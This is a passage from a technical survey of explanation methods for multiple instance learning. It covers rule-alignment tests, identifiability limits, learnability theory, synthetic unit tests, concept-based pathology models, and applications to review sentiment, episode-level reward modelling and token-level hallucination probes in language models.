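For TP53, the two methods performed almost equally on the attention model, which processes patches separately before pooling. On TransMIL, where patches exchange information, Single was far worse. Single also failed badly on the wrongly classified HPV slide from section four. TransMIL's output for the whole slide was close to 0, but it gave every patch by itself a score between 0.95 and 0.97. A transformer trained on thousands of patches at a time may not produce meaningful outputs for one patch.

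The larger comparison by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (section five) was less favourable to relevance propagation. Single did best even on Mamba models, which also share information between patches. A model's ability to combine instances is therefore not enough reason to reject a method that tests them separately.

### Testing a readable rule

All the methods so far give each instance one number. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Symb-xMIL*, instead test whether a model behaves as if it followed a rule such as "4 and 7". They sort the instances into a few meaningful groups and run the model on every combination of groups. For each candidate rule, they mark a combination 1 if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The alignment score is the correlation between these marks and the model's outputs.

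Here is an invented example with two groups. The last three columns show which combinations satisfy each rule.

| Digits left in the bag | Model output | 4 and 7 | 4 or 7 | If 4, then 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the 4s | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the 7s | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment score | | 0.995 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The outputs match "4 and 7" almost perfectly, so this method can make the distinction that Combined and MILLI miss. Luo and colleagues confirmed this with three transformers, each trained on one of the rules in the table. They used three groups (4s, 7s and all other digits) and 39 candidate rules. The true rule ranked first each time, with average alignment scores of 0.951, 0.992 and 0.967, compared with 0.761, 0.675 and 0.779 for the runners-up.

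The test was easier than a real application because the researchers already knew which digits mattered. If each of the ten digits had its own group, there would be 1,024 combinations to run and far more possible rules. The method can only select a rule from its list, and it depends on someone grouping the instances sensibly.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the rule determines the prediction. If the outputs in the table were 0.981, 0.982, 0.983 and 0.999, the alignment with "4 and 7" would still be 0.995, but the model would classify all four bags as positive, so the outputs need checking as well as the score.

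Luo and colleagues also applied the method to transformers that detect metastases in lymph nodes almost perfectly. They divided the patches into tumour, normal and mixed, then clustered the 160 cancerous slides into four groups using each slide's 39 alignment scores. The largest group, with 68 slides, mostly matched "mixed or tumour", as a pathologist would expect. In another group, the main rule was "normal or mixed", which suggests that the model treated some normal tissue as evidence of cancer.

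To test this, Luo and colleagues moved normal patches from slides in that group into matching healthy slides. The prediction changed to cancer in 21 of 25 cases. They suspect a spurious cue, but the experiment shows only that the patches carry some signal. Models can also learn from tissue around a tumour, as the HIPPO experiments in section five showed, and that signal may be biologically real.

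Luo and colleagues' most ambitious application is less convincing. They grouped head and neck cancer patients by how a model that predicts HPV infection behaved on their slides, and found that the groups differed in survival (p = 0.04). Grouping the patients by actual HPV status separated survival slightly less clearly (p = 0.06). But random groups with the same mix of infected and uninfected patients did about as well 9% of the time. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

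### Choosing a method when instances interact

Post-hoc methods were the better choice on the digit tasks, where relevance propagation on an ordinary attention model outperformed the additive model's own scores in all three of Hense and colleagues' experiments. An additive model gives an exact account of its logit, but this is less useful if the model has failed to learn the rule. The case for post-hoc methods is weaker on real slides, because the additive models were nearly as accurate as the alternatives there, and their exact explanations may be more useful than approximate explanations of a slightly more accurate model.

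A model can also combine instances in the encoder and then add up their scores. It can give an embedding a high score only when that embedding reflects both a 4 and a 7, so the sum no longer has to represent the pair. The additive version of TransMIL in section three works this way and was about as accurate as the original. MILLET's convolutional encoders can do the same for two events within one receptive field. However, the scores then no longer locate the evidence precisely, as section six describes.

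For an existing model, comparing the Single and One Removed maps can reveal an interaction that their average hides. A high Single score and a low One Removed score suggest that other instances provide the same evidence. The opposite pattern suggests that the instance matters only together with others. Both scores can be zero if the rule is "4 and 7" and the bag contains several of each digit, because one digit alone is not enough and removing one still leaves both kinds in the bag. Removing all the 4s or all the 7s at once, as Luo and colleagues do, would still change the prediction.

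## What bag labels and locations leave undetermined

A model can learn a rule such as "4 and 7" from bag labels because some bags contain only one of the two digits. If the digits always appeared together, the labels could not show whether the 4, the 7 or the pair determined the label.

Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, give the example of a search for photographs of spoons. Every photograph with a spoon also shows a fork, and no photograph without a spoon shows one. Suppose a model cuts each photograph into patches, adds up the patch scores and subtracts 2 to get the logit for "spoon". One patch shows the spoon, one shows the fork, and the others score 0. These invented models share the score differently:

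| Model | Score of the spoon | Score of the fork | Logit with both | Logit with neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Any other pair of scores that sums to 4 would work, even 6 and −2. All these models give any particular photograph the same probability, so the bag labels don't favour one model over another. Model C classifies every photograph correctly and highlights only forks. Its map would also pass a removal test, because the model depends on the fork. More photographs of the same kind would not distinguish the models, but a photograph of a fork alone, labelled "no spoon", would, because model C wrongly gives it a logit of 2 and model A gives it −2.

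Training still produces one split, possibly for reasons unrelated to spoons. Weight decay, for example, favours small weights in the classifier. If the spoon and the fork produce equally strong signals in separate parts of the embedding, the smallest weights that fit give each a score of 2. If the fork's signal is twice as strong, the scores are 3.2 for the fork and 0.8 for the spoon.

### Shortcuts that track the label

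Real data rarely contain a pair as inseparable as the fork and the spoon, but a background that often appears with an object can also make the object hard to locate. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, treat finding an object from image labels as multiple instance learning, with patches as instances. They assume that a model has learned the exact probability of the label "duck" given each kind of patch. They prove that a threshold on these probabilities can separate the duck from the background only if every part of the duck predicts the label at least as well as every kind of background does.

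Image labels can fail to separate an object from its background. In an invented example, photographs labelled "duck" contain 100 patches of webbed feet and 4,000 patches of water, while other photographs contain 100 patches of similar feet, on geese, and 1,000 patches of water. The probability of "duck" is then 0.5 for feet and 0.8 for water, so any threshold that includes the feet also includes the water. Adding photographs of empty lakes with 7,000 more water patches would lower the probability for water to 0.33, and a threshold could then include the feet without the water. Choe and colleagues recommend collecting such photographs, or labelling the object's location in a few images.

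They also argue that much of the field's apparent progress came from researchers using location labels to tune their methods. When they tuned every method on the same small set of labelled locations, five newer methods did not greatly improve on class activation mapping. On ImageNet, a model trained directly on those locations, with ten images per class, outperformed all of them.

A shortcut can also come from the equipment. Suppose 500 heart recordings show an irregular rhythm and 500 a regular one, and one hospital's recorder, which adds a faint hum, made 475 of the irregular recordings and 25 of the regular ones. A model that detects only the hum is 95% accurate on these data, but only 50% accurate in a hospital that uses one recorder for all patients and has equal numbers of both rhythms. The 50 recordings it misclassifies raise the training loss, but this helps only if the model can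 find a better cue.

The hum is present throughout the recording, so a map cannot locate it. High scores might fall where the hum is easiest to detect, perhaps in the quiet stretches between beats. Stain on a slide can be more misleading. Tumours often have densely packed nuclei, which absorb a lot of stain, so a model that relies on the shade of the stain could highlight the tumour and match a pathologist's outlines. Hashimoto and colleagues list staining artefacts and biases in the data set among the possible causes of high attention.

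### When bag labels are enough

Doran and Ray show that bag labels can be enough to learn instance labels if every kind of negative instance sometimes appears in a negative bag. Their argument starts by giving each instance the label of its bag. Under the standard assumption, a positive instance never appears in a negative bag, so its label is always right. A negative instance gets the wrong label whenever it appears in a positive bag. The argument therefore requires each negative instance to get the right label at least a fraction γ of the time, for some γ above zero. The forks appear only in positive bags, so their γ is 0 and they don't meet this condition.

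The learner can then look for a rule that labels every instance from the negative bags negative and as many of the other instances as possible positive. The number of examples needed to guarantee an error rate below ε grows roughly as 1/(εγ). If some negative instance appears in a negative bag only 1% of the time, the guarantee requires at least 100 times as many examples as it would with γ = 1.

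Even simpler training is enough to rank the instances. An ordinary classifier trained on the copied labels learns how often each kind of instance comes from a positive bag. This frequency is 1 for positive instances and at most 1 − γ for negative ones, so the positive instances rank higher. In Doran and Ray's experiments, such classifiers often ranked instances very well even though their accuracy was poor. The copied labels don't determine where to put the threshold.

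Bag labels alone are not enough to check the condition. A pattern that appears only in positive bags may be the true cause or, like the fork, may only accompany it, and someone who knows the subject has to decide which. Predicting bag labels doesn't require the condition to hold. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) shows how to turn a suitable learner for single instances into one for bags, with a running time that grows only polynomially with bag size. So there is another reason, besides those in section one, not to judge instance predictions by bag accuracy.

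### Which pooling methods can learn instances

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, ask a different question: if a model can learn the bag labels, does its pooling method allow it to learn the instances too? "Learnable" here means that, with enough training data, the model's error will very probably be close to the lowest its design allows. Their main condition is that the lowest possible error for bags must equal the sum of the lowest possible errors for the instances, or a weighted sum if instances depend on one another. They also require that an instance's prediction use nothing from outside that instance. They reach these verdicts:

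| Pooling | Independent instances | Instances that may depend on one another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of embeddings | not learnable | not learnable |
| Attention | not learnable | not learnable |
| Additive | not learnable | not learnable |
| Instance | learnable | not learnable |
| Conjunctive | learnable | learnable |

Attention and additive pooling fail because they classify embeddings that already include attention weights, which depend on the rest of the bag. A weighted embedding therefore no longer describes one patch alone, which is why Jang and Kwon dispute the proof that links Additive MIL to Shapley values.

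They tested the verdicts on bags of ten handwritten digits. Each bag belonged to one of four classes, defined by rules such as "contains a 1 but no 7". The table shows the AUROC, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | Bags | Instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL was the best model at classifying bags but was close to guessing on instances. Making the attention weights more even raised the additive model's instance score from 0.767 to 0.853, which fits the idea that scaling the embeddings lowers that score. The conjunctive model was clearly the best on instances, although its F1 score was still lower for instances (0.64) than for bags (0.79).

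The verdicts are too strong for linear classifiers. With a linear classifier, attention, additive and conjunctive pooling compute the same function apart from the bias, as section three showed. If one method meets the theorem's conditions and the others don't, the difference can only come from which quantity is used as the instance prediction.

A more serious limitation is that Jang and Kwon measure an instance's error against its bag's label, not its own hidden label. By that measure, predicting "spoon" for every fork counts as correct. Conjunctive pooling can meet all their conditions and still highlight the forks, so their result does not replace Doran and Ray's requirement about negative bags. *LadderMIL*, a 2025 model, uses their condition on outside information in its own argument about instances, where the condition has the same limitation.

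Jang and Kwon's most useful result for time series is about positional information. They conclude that MILLET fails their test despite its conjunctive pooling, because it adds positional encodings to the embeddings it classifies. They also rule out recurrent encoders, which carry information from one time point to the next. Strictly, the same argument rules out convolutional encoders with filters longer than one reading, including MILLET's. On WebTraffic, they supplied positional information to different parts of the model and measured localisation by NDCG@n. The score without any positional information was 0.676.

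| Source of the information | Attention only | Class scores only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positional encoding | 0.727 | 0.642 | 0.665 |
| Recurrent network | 0.714 | 0.523 | 0.620 |

The maps improved when positional information was supplied only to the attention step, and got worse when it was supplied to the class scores. AOPCR, the removal measure from section five, showed the same pattern. This agrees with the algebra in section six, where a positional term in the class score added the same wave to every map. The paper has no error bars, but supplying position only to the attention step is a simple enough change to MILLET to be worth trying.

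### Algorithmic unit tests

Five prominent deep models mentioned in section one failed Raff and Holt's tests of the standard assumption. The tests are artificial data sets that work like software unit tests. In the basic test, each instance is a list of 16 random numbers. Background instances have numbers around 0. Positive instances have numbers that are either more widely spread or centred on 1. "Poison" instances have all their numbers near −10, which makes them very easy to recognise.

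In training, every negative bag contains a poison instance and no positive bag does. In the test data, the poison moves to the positive bags. Under the standard assumption, this should make no difference. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in the test. These are the results with 100,000 training bags:

| Model | Training AUC | Test AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mi-Net (maximum of instance scores) | 0.998 | 1.000 |
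| CausalMIL | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net (combines embeddings) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Pooling by Ilse and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Graph network | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | 0.495 | 0.488 |

An AUC of 0 means the model ranked every negative bag above every positive one. Four models had learned to predict "positive" unless they found poison. Raff and Holt count the Hopfield network as a fifth failure, but it never learned the training data, so its result is weak evidence about the assumption.

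A model that labels a bag positive unless it contains a poison instance has nothing to highlight in a positive bag, like the model trained on slides with blue squares in section five. Suppose the model starts from a logit of +3, each poison instance adds −6, and everything else adds 0. A positive training bag's logit then comes entirely from the starting value. A rescaled map, like those in section two, would still have a brightest instance. Raff and Holt point out that attackers can exploit this kind of rule in malware detection by padding a harmful file with harmless content.

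mi-Net passes because a low score cannot pull down a maximum. To classify the negative bags correctly, it has to score the background low as well, which leaves only the positive instances to tell the bags apart. Jang and Kwon say their theory explains the result, because the models that passed score instances before pooling. But scoring first is not enough. If a model averages its instance scores, it can give the background a small positive score and the poison a large negative one, fit the training data perfectly and fail the test. Raff and Holt did not test additive or conjunctive pooling, and both allow the same solution.

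Taking the maximum instance score stops a model from using the absence of something as evidence for the positive class, but a fork that appears only in positive bags can still receive the highest score.

Raff and Holt stress that passing a test does not prove a model correct. One older method gives every instance its bag's label, which ignores the assumption by design, yet it passed the basic test with an AUC of 0.998. So a model doesn't always use a shortcut that its design permits. Two further tests require two kinds of positive instance to occur together. One of them includes the poison again, and there the pooling by Ilse and colleagues scored 1.000 while TransMIL scored 0. The other fills negative test bags with 35 to 40 copies of one kind, to catch models that respond to quantity. There the pooling by Ilse and colleagues scored 0.477 and TransMIL scored 1.000.

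Failing the basic test is a fault only where the standard assumption is true. Doran, Latham and Ray, in *A Unifying Framework for Learning Bag Labels from Generalized Multiple-Instance Data*, give the example of a "sunny beach", which needs sand and sea but no clouds, so a model for that label has to use the absence of clouds as evidence.

Later tests examine dependence between instances, which Raff and Holt did not. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) introduced synthetic data to test it. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026) compares models with the best possible classifier, which is known because the researchers generated part of the data. Even with 10,000 training scans, TransMIL and a model with smoothed attention barely beat plain averaging, and their AUROC was at least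 0.04 below the best possible. *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (2026) reports that a simple baseline was better than attention and transformer models at finding the right place in brain scans. None of these papers shows that the popular models now satisfy the standard assumption.

### Naming what the model responded to

A heatmap does not show which property of the tissue affected the prediction. One model may respond to the shape of the nuclei in a tumour and another to their colour. Their heatmaps could be identical, but only the second model would fail when a laboratory changes its stain.

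Some models address this by replacing the embedding with a list of named features and keeping the last step linear. In the simplest version, patch p has attention weight a_p and a value h_pi for feature i, and the feature has weight w_i for the class:

logit = b + sum over patches p and features i of (w_i × a_p × h_pi)

Adding up the terms for one patch gives that patch's contribution, and adding up the terms for one feature gives the feature's contribution. Here is an invented slide with two patches:

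| | Enlarged nuclei | Blur | Total for the patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch 1 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Patch 2 | +0.1 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Total for the feature | +1.3 | +1.7 | +3.0 |

A heatmap would colour both patches the same. The feature totals show that more than half of the evidence came from blur.

*SI-MIL* (Kapse, Pati and colleagues, 2023) uses measurements that pathologists can recognise. A separate network outlines the nuclei and sorts them into five types, and software then measures their size, shape, texture and arrangement. An ordinary attention model selects 20 patches, and a linear formula predicts the label from the measurements in those patches. The attention model and the formula are trained together.

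Concept MIL, from *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, also selects 20 patches but describes them with 13 or 14 phrases, such as "disorganized cells". GPT-4o proposed the phrases and a pathologist revised them. CONCH, a model trained on pathology images and their captions, scores how closely each patch matches each phrase.

*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) describes ProtoMIL, which gets its features from a sparse autoencoder. This network converts a patch's 512-number embedding into 2,048 numbers, one per feature, and reconstructs the embedding from them. A penalty keeps most of the 2,048 numbers at zero. An average of 10 features were active per patch, and only 74 were ever active across 7.7 million patches. A pathologist looks at the ten patches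 that activate each feature most strongly, then names the feature.

The table compares the accuracy of each model with that of an attention model tested in the same paper.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Attention model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SI-MIL | Lung cancer type | 88.4% | 89.6% |
| SI-MIL | Breast cancer type | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| SI-MIL | Mutation density in colorectal cancer | 88.4% | 90.4% |
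| Concept MIL | Lymph node metastases | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Concept MIL | Prostate cancer | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| ProtoMIL | Lymph node metastases | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| ProtoMIL | Prostate cancer | 91.6% | 89.2% |

Named features reduce accuracy only slightly here, but SI-MIL and Concept MIL still rely partly on unnamed ones. The attention model that selects the 20 patches uses ordinary embeddings, and the explanation doesn't cover why it selected them. Without embedding-based selection, Concept MIL's accuracy on lymph nodes fell to 62.3%. A linear model that used only SI-MIL's measurements reached 76.7% on lung cancer.

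### Checking the names

One pathologist rated the ten most influential features that SI-MIL reported for each of 20 breast cancer slides. The pathologist judged 44.5% highly relevant, 28.3% moderately relevant and 27.2% not relevant. Kapse and colleagues suspect that some of the irrelevant features come from mistakes by the network that classifies the nuclei. If so, a feature named after tumour nuclei may partly measure something else.

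For Concept MIL, three pathologists looked at the selected patches from 20 slides and chose the five most significant phrases for each. The table shows the average share of the five phrases that two choosers had in common. The last column gives the share expected if both chose at random, which is 5/13 for lymph nodes and 5/14 for the prostate.

| Task | Model and pathologist | Two pathologists | Random choice |
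| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lymph node metastases | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

On prostate slides, the model agreed with the pathologists no more than random choice would. These results only modestly support the paper's conclusion that the model's concepts align with those of pathologists for lymph nodes, and they don't support it for the prostate. The explanations did seem useful for spotting errors. For each of the four misclassified slides, at least two of the three pathologists were unsure and wanted further examination.

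The names can also be wrong. In early tests, CONCH gave patches of fat cells high scores for "fibrous tissue". A pathologist then checked five high-scoring patches for each phrase, and the researchers removed phrases that did not fit. Other phrases are accurate but explain little. The lymph node list includes "tumor cells", but telling a doctor that a model predicted a tumour because it detected tumour cells explains almost nothing.

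ProtoMIL's features are named only after they are learned, so the names depend on each feature having a single meaning. The pathologist judged that 75% of the features active on lymph node slides and 86% of those active on prostate slides had one. Even for these features, the ten strongest examples may not represent the many patches that activate a feature weakly.

ProtoMIL provides the best evidence that names can expose a shortcut. On prostate slides, three of its ten most influential features reflected poor focus and tissue edges and carried no diagnostic information. Sun and colleagues set the unwanted features to zero and retrained the model, and accuracy stayed at 91.6%. The removed features can no longer affect the prediction, but some features with mixed meanings might still carry information about blur. Testing the model on sharp and blurred copies of the same slides would show whether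 they do.

Naming the concepts does not remove the ambiguity in the spoon and fork example. Concept MIL's list for lymph nodes includes both "enlarged nuclei" and "large nuclei". If the two phrases get nearly the same score on every patch, the labels don't determine how to divide the weight between them, so one could appear decisive and the other irrelevant.

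## Scores for words and actions from labels on whole texts and episodes

A customer who gives a restaurant two stars doesn't rate each sentence of the review, and someone who watches a robot attempt a task may judge only the whole attempt. Multiple instance learning can turn these overall judgements into scores for individual sentences or actions. With language models, researchers have mostly used it to improve predictions about whole texts, and few have checked whether the scores for single words are right.

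### Sentences in a review

Angelidis and Lapata (2017), in *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, treat a review as a bag and its sentences as instances. In a second version, the instances are clauses, because a sentence such as "I didn't like most dishes, but the burger was brilliant" contains two opposite opinions.

Their network, MILNET, encodes each segment separately and computes a list of probabilities p for it, one per star rating. The prediction for the review is

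p(review) = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a_m p_m

where the a's are softmax attention weights. This is the same order of steps as in conjunctive pooling, six years before MILLET, except that MILNET averages probabilities and MILLET averages logits. The difference matters when one segment is extreme. Suppose two equally weighted sentences have logits of +6 and −2 for "positive". Their probabilities are 0.998 and 0.119, which average to 0.56. Averaging the logits first gives +2, or a probability of 0.88. In MILNET, a single very emphatic sentence can't outweigh the rest of the review unless attention lets it.

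A recurrent network passes information between the segments, but MILNET uses its output only to compute the attention weights, so each segment's probabilities depend on that segment alone. Jang and Kwon got their best localisation scores on WebTraffic with a similar arrangement that supplied context only to the attention step.

Angelidis and Lapata compute one number per segment, its polarity, by giving the five ratings the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and averaging them using the segment's probabilities. Multiplying the polarity by the segment's attention weight gives the "gated" polarity. Both steps are linear, so the gated polarities are signed contributions that add up exactly to the polarity of the whole review. They also avoid the arbitrary zero described in section four, because they come from probabilities instead of logits, and the middle rating provides a natural neutral point.

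Angelidis and Lapata trained MILNET on two collections of more than 330,000 reviews each, from Yelp and the film site IMDB. To check the segment scores, they had annotators label every segment of 197 reviews as negative, neutral or positive. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three classes, where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Yelp sentences | Yelp clauses | IMDB sentences | IMDB clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
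| Polarity of the whole review × attention | 56.6 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| MILNET, polarity | 61.4 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 57.7 |
| MILNET, gated polarity | 63.4 | 59.9 | 64.0 | 59.9 |
| Network trained on segment labels | 56.2 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

On sentences, MILNET did better than a network trained directly on segment labels. That network had only one or two thousand labelled segments to learn from, while MILNET had about 250,000 reviews, so the result reflects how easy review labels are to collect more than their quality.

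The baseline in the first row is an ordinary attention model with no segment predictions. It gives every segment the polarity of the whole review and relies on attention to push unimportant segments towards zero. On two of the four data sets, its score was not significantly different from MILNET's. Positive reviews contain more positive segments than negative reviews do, so copying the review's polarity gets many segments right. Separate predictions have an advantage in mixed reviews. In one four-star review, the attention model gave "but nothing wowed me" a polarity of +0.26, the same as every other clause, while MILNET gave it −0.07.

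Neutral segments seem to be the hardest to classify. MILNET was 94.0% and 91.9% accurate on two other sets of 1,000 sentences with only positive and negative labels. Angelidis and Lapata used labelled segments to choose the thresholds between negative, neutral and positive, so the F1 scores in the table depend on segment labels as well as review labels.

### Rewards for single steps

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A formula for the reward can be hard to write, so researchers sometimes train a reward model on people's judgements of what the agent did. These models usually assume that the reward for a step depends only on the situation and the action at that moment. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) dropped this assumption in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple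 Instance Learning*, because a person's judgement of one moment may depend on what happened before it.

Each episode is a bag, each time step is an instance, and the label is the episode's total reward. The model carries a hidden state h from step to step. With s for the situation and a for the action,

h after the step = δ(h before the step, s, a)

total = sum over steps of R(s, a, h after the step)

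Training adjusts δ and R so that the predicted totals match the labels. It never uses the true reward for a single step.

The experiments used five tasks in which the reward depends on something the agent's current situation doesn't show.

| Task | Hidden information |
| --- | --- |
| Timer | A treasure zone costs 1 point per step until step 50, then earns 1 |
| Moving | The treasure zone slides left and right |
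| Key | The treasure zone pays only after the agent has fetched a key |
| Charger | The treasure zone pays more the longer the agent has charged |
| Lunar Lander | A spacecraft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover |

Early and colleagues compared four models. One has no memory and scores each step separately. The other three use an LSTM, a recurrent network, here with a memory of just two numbers. The first predicts only the total reward, and the researchers take the change in that prediction at each step as the step's reward. The second predicts a reward at every step and adds them up. The third does the same but also receives the current step directly, so the memory only has to store the past. The table shows the mean squared error on the Key task and on Dial, a simpler artificial data set in which each instance turns a dial and the reward is the dial's position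 times a given value.

| Model | Key, totals | Key, steps | Dial, totals | Dial, steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 | 5.489 | 0.954 |
| LSTM, predicts only the total | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.434 | 0.244 |
| LSTM, adds up step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| LSTM, adds up step rewards, with direct input | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

On the Key task, the model that predicts only the total predicted totals most accurately, but its step rewards were barely better than those of the model with no memory. The two models that add up step rewards predicted the rewards of single steps far more accurately. This is about the clearest evidence in this field that scoring instances before pooling can improve the instance scores.

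The labels alone don't guarantee accurate rewards for individual steps, though. Every Key episode lasts 100 steps, so adding 0.5 to each of the first 50 rewards and subtracting 0.5 from each of the last 50 leaves every total unchanged. A model that keeps track of time could learn these shifted rewards and still fit the labels perfectly. The small errors show that training didn't produce such a model.

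On Lunar Lander, where the true rewards are never negative, the models sometimes predicted negative rewards and made up for them with positive ones that were too large. The researchers changed the output function to discourage negative predictions, which helped, but some training runs still got stuck. They reported only the best five of ten runs, ranked by the error on single steps. Someone with real human labels could not rank the runs that way, because they would not know the true step rewards. But most of the rejected runs also predicted the totals badly, so that person could still identify them by their error on the totals.

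The researchers next tested whether the learned rewards were good enough to train an agent. They gave agents the reward model's hidden state as well as its rewards, and scored their behaviour with the true rewards. Agents trained with the last model in the table came closest to those trained with the true rewards and the true hidden information, and did even better than them on Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, agents learned to land with any of the three LSTM models, but learned to hover reliably only with the last one. Agents that had the true rewards but no hidden state did badly because they couldn't tell when the treasure was worth entering.

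The memory has only two numbers, so it can be plotted. For Timer, the points lie along a curve in order of time and are more spread out around step 50, when the reward for the treasure changes from negative to positive. For Key, the points form separate groups for episodes before and after the agent picks up the key. The researchers also steered the agent along hand-written routes to check that the memory changed when it should. For Charger, the plot showed the charge level as the agent moved in and out of the charging zone.

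The plots of the hidden state show which earlier event made a reward possible, while the step rewards show only when the total rose. In a successful Key episode, the model correctly gives a reward of 0 for picking up the key and 1 for each step in the treasure zone. A map of these rewards would highlight only the treasure, although the total would have been 0 without the key.

All of these labels came from a program that knew the exact total. People find it easier to say which of two episodes is better than to give an exact total. Early and colleagues tested one kind of human error by swapping labels between episodes. On nearly every measure, their best model stayed ahead of the model with no memory, which had clean labels, until they had swapped at least 30% of the labels.

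### What a token's activation contains

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations while the language model stays fixed. If the text is the bag and the tokens are the instances, the activations serve as the embeddings.

In the models discussed here, every layer updates a token's activation with information from the tokens before it. After several layers, the activation's receptive field, meaning the text it can reflect, covers everything up to that token and nothing after it. MILNET, by contrast, encodes its segments one at a time.

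Given the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", a probe for false statements might give its highest score to "Sydney", but it could equally favour the full stop, whose activation can summarise the sentence. The score could even rise at "is", because the activation there is used to choose the next word and may already reflect uncertainty about the answer. The probe can classify the sentence correctly in all three cases, but only in the first is the high score on the mistaken word.

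*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling activations across positions can give a probe signals that no single position retains, because earlier information reaches later positions only in compressed and filtered form.

### Hallucination detection from labels on whole answers

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement by a language model. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, treat each answer as a bag that is positive if it contains a hallucination. They make the standard assumption, under which a correct answer contains no hallucinated tokens. Their method, HaMI, works in four steps:

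1. A small network gives every token a score between 0 and 1, based on its activation in one layer.
2. For an answer of l tokens, HaMI selects the k highest scores, where k is a tenth of l, rounded down, plus 1.
3. The average of those k scores is the score of the answer.
4. Training raises this average for hallucinated answers and lowers it for correct ones. A further penalty keeps the scores of neighbouring tokens similar.

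The answers average between 10 and 18 tokens, so HaMI usually selects two. The full version also multiplies every activation in an answer by a factor that reflects how consistently the model answers the same question over several attempts. The factor is the same for every token in the answer, so it can't help locate the mistake.

On four question sets and three language models, HaMI's AUROC was between 0.774 and 0.903. Token selection accounts for a small part of that performance. When Niu and colleagues used only the last token instead of selecting tokens, the AUROC fell by 0.007 to 0.030 in four comparisons. It fell by 0.020 to 0.043 when they removed the consistency factor.

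Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, tested HaMI again alongside simpler kinds of pooling. Their preferred model computes 256 learned features for each token and takes the maximum of each feature over the whole answer. With u for the features of token i and w for the weights of the final layer,

v_j = max over tokens i of u_ij

logit = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₂₅₆v₂₅₆

Different features can take their maximum from different tokens, so the model can combine evidence from several tokens, whereas HaMI scores each token separately.

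The table shows the AUROC for three language models. The short-answer figures are averages over four question sets. The long answers are responses to prompts from the LongFact collection and are limited to 1,024 tokens.

| Method | Short: Llama 8B | Short: Mistral 12B | Short: Llama 70B | Long: Llama 8B | Long: Mistral 12B | Long: Llama 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last token | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 | 0.748 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
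| HaMI without the factor | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| HaMI | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Mean | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

On short answers, selecting tokens without the consistency factor was hardly better than using the last token, and plain averaging beat it in 11 of the 12 settings. The last token can probably summarise the others well when there are only a dozen of them. On long answers, every kind of pooling beat the last token, which suggests that the last token does not capture some of the evidence earlier in the text.

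The long-answer results are less certain than their reported precision suggests. At the 1,024-token limit, the training data contained only 69 hallucinated answers for Mistral and 35 for the larger Llama. There were also no reference answers, so another language model labelled the answers from its own knowledge.

Both simpler models could provide exact token contributions, although Fujikawa and Sato don't report any. Their mean model averages the features and applies a linear layer, so by the algebra in section three its logit is the average of one score per token. In the maximum model, each feature takes its value from a single token, ties aside, so the whole term w_j v_j can be assigned to that token. Suppose there are two features with weights of +1.5 and −0.5. Token B has the highest value of the first feature, 2.0, and token A has the highest value of the second, 3.0. Token B then contributes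 +3.0, token A contributes −1.5 and every other token contributes 0, for a logit of 1.5. But deleting token B would not lower the logit by 3.0, because the token with the next-highest value of the first feature would take its place.

### Mean, maximum or attention

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six ways of pooling. Their probes detect conversations in which a language model's output could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained on artificial conversations and tested on six other data sets. With x for the activation of a token and θ for learned weights, the six scores for a text are:

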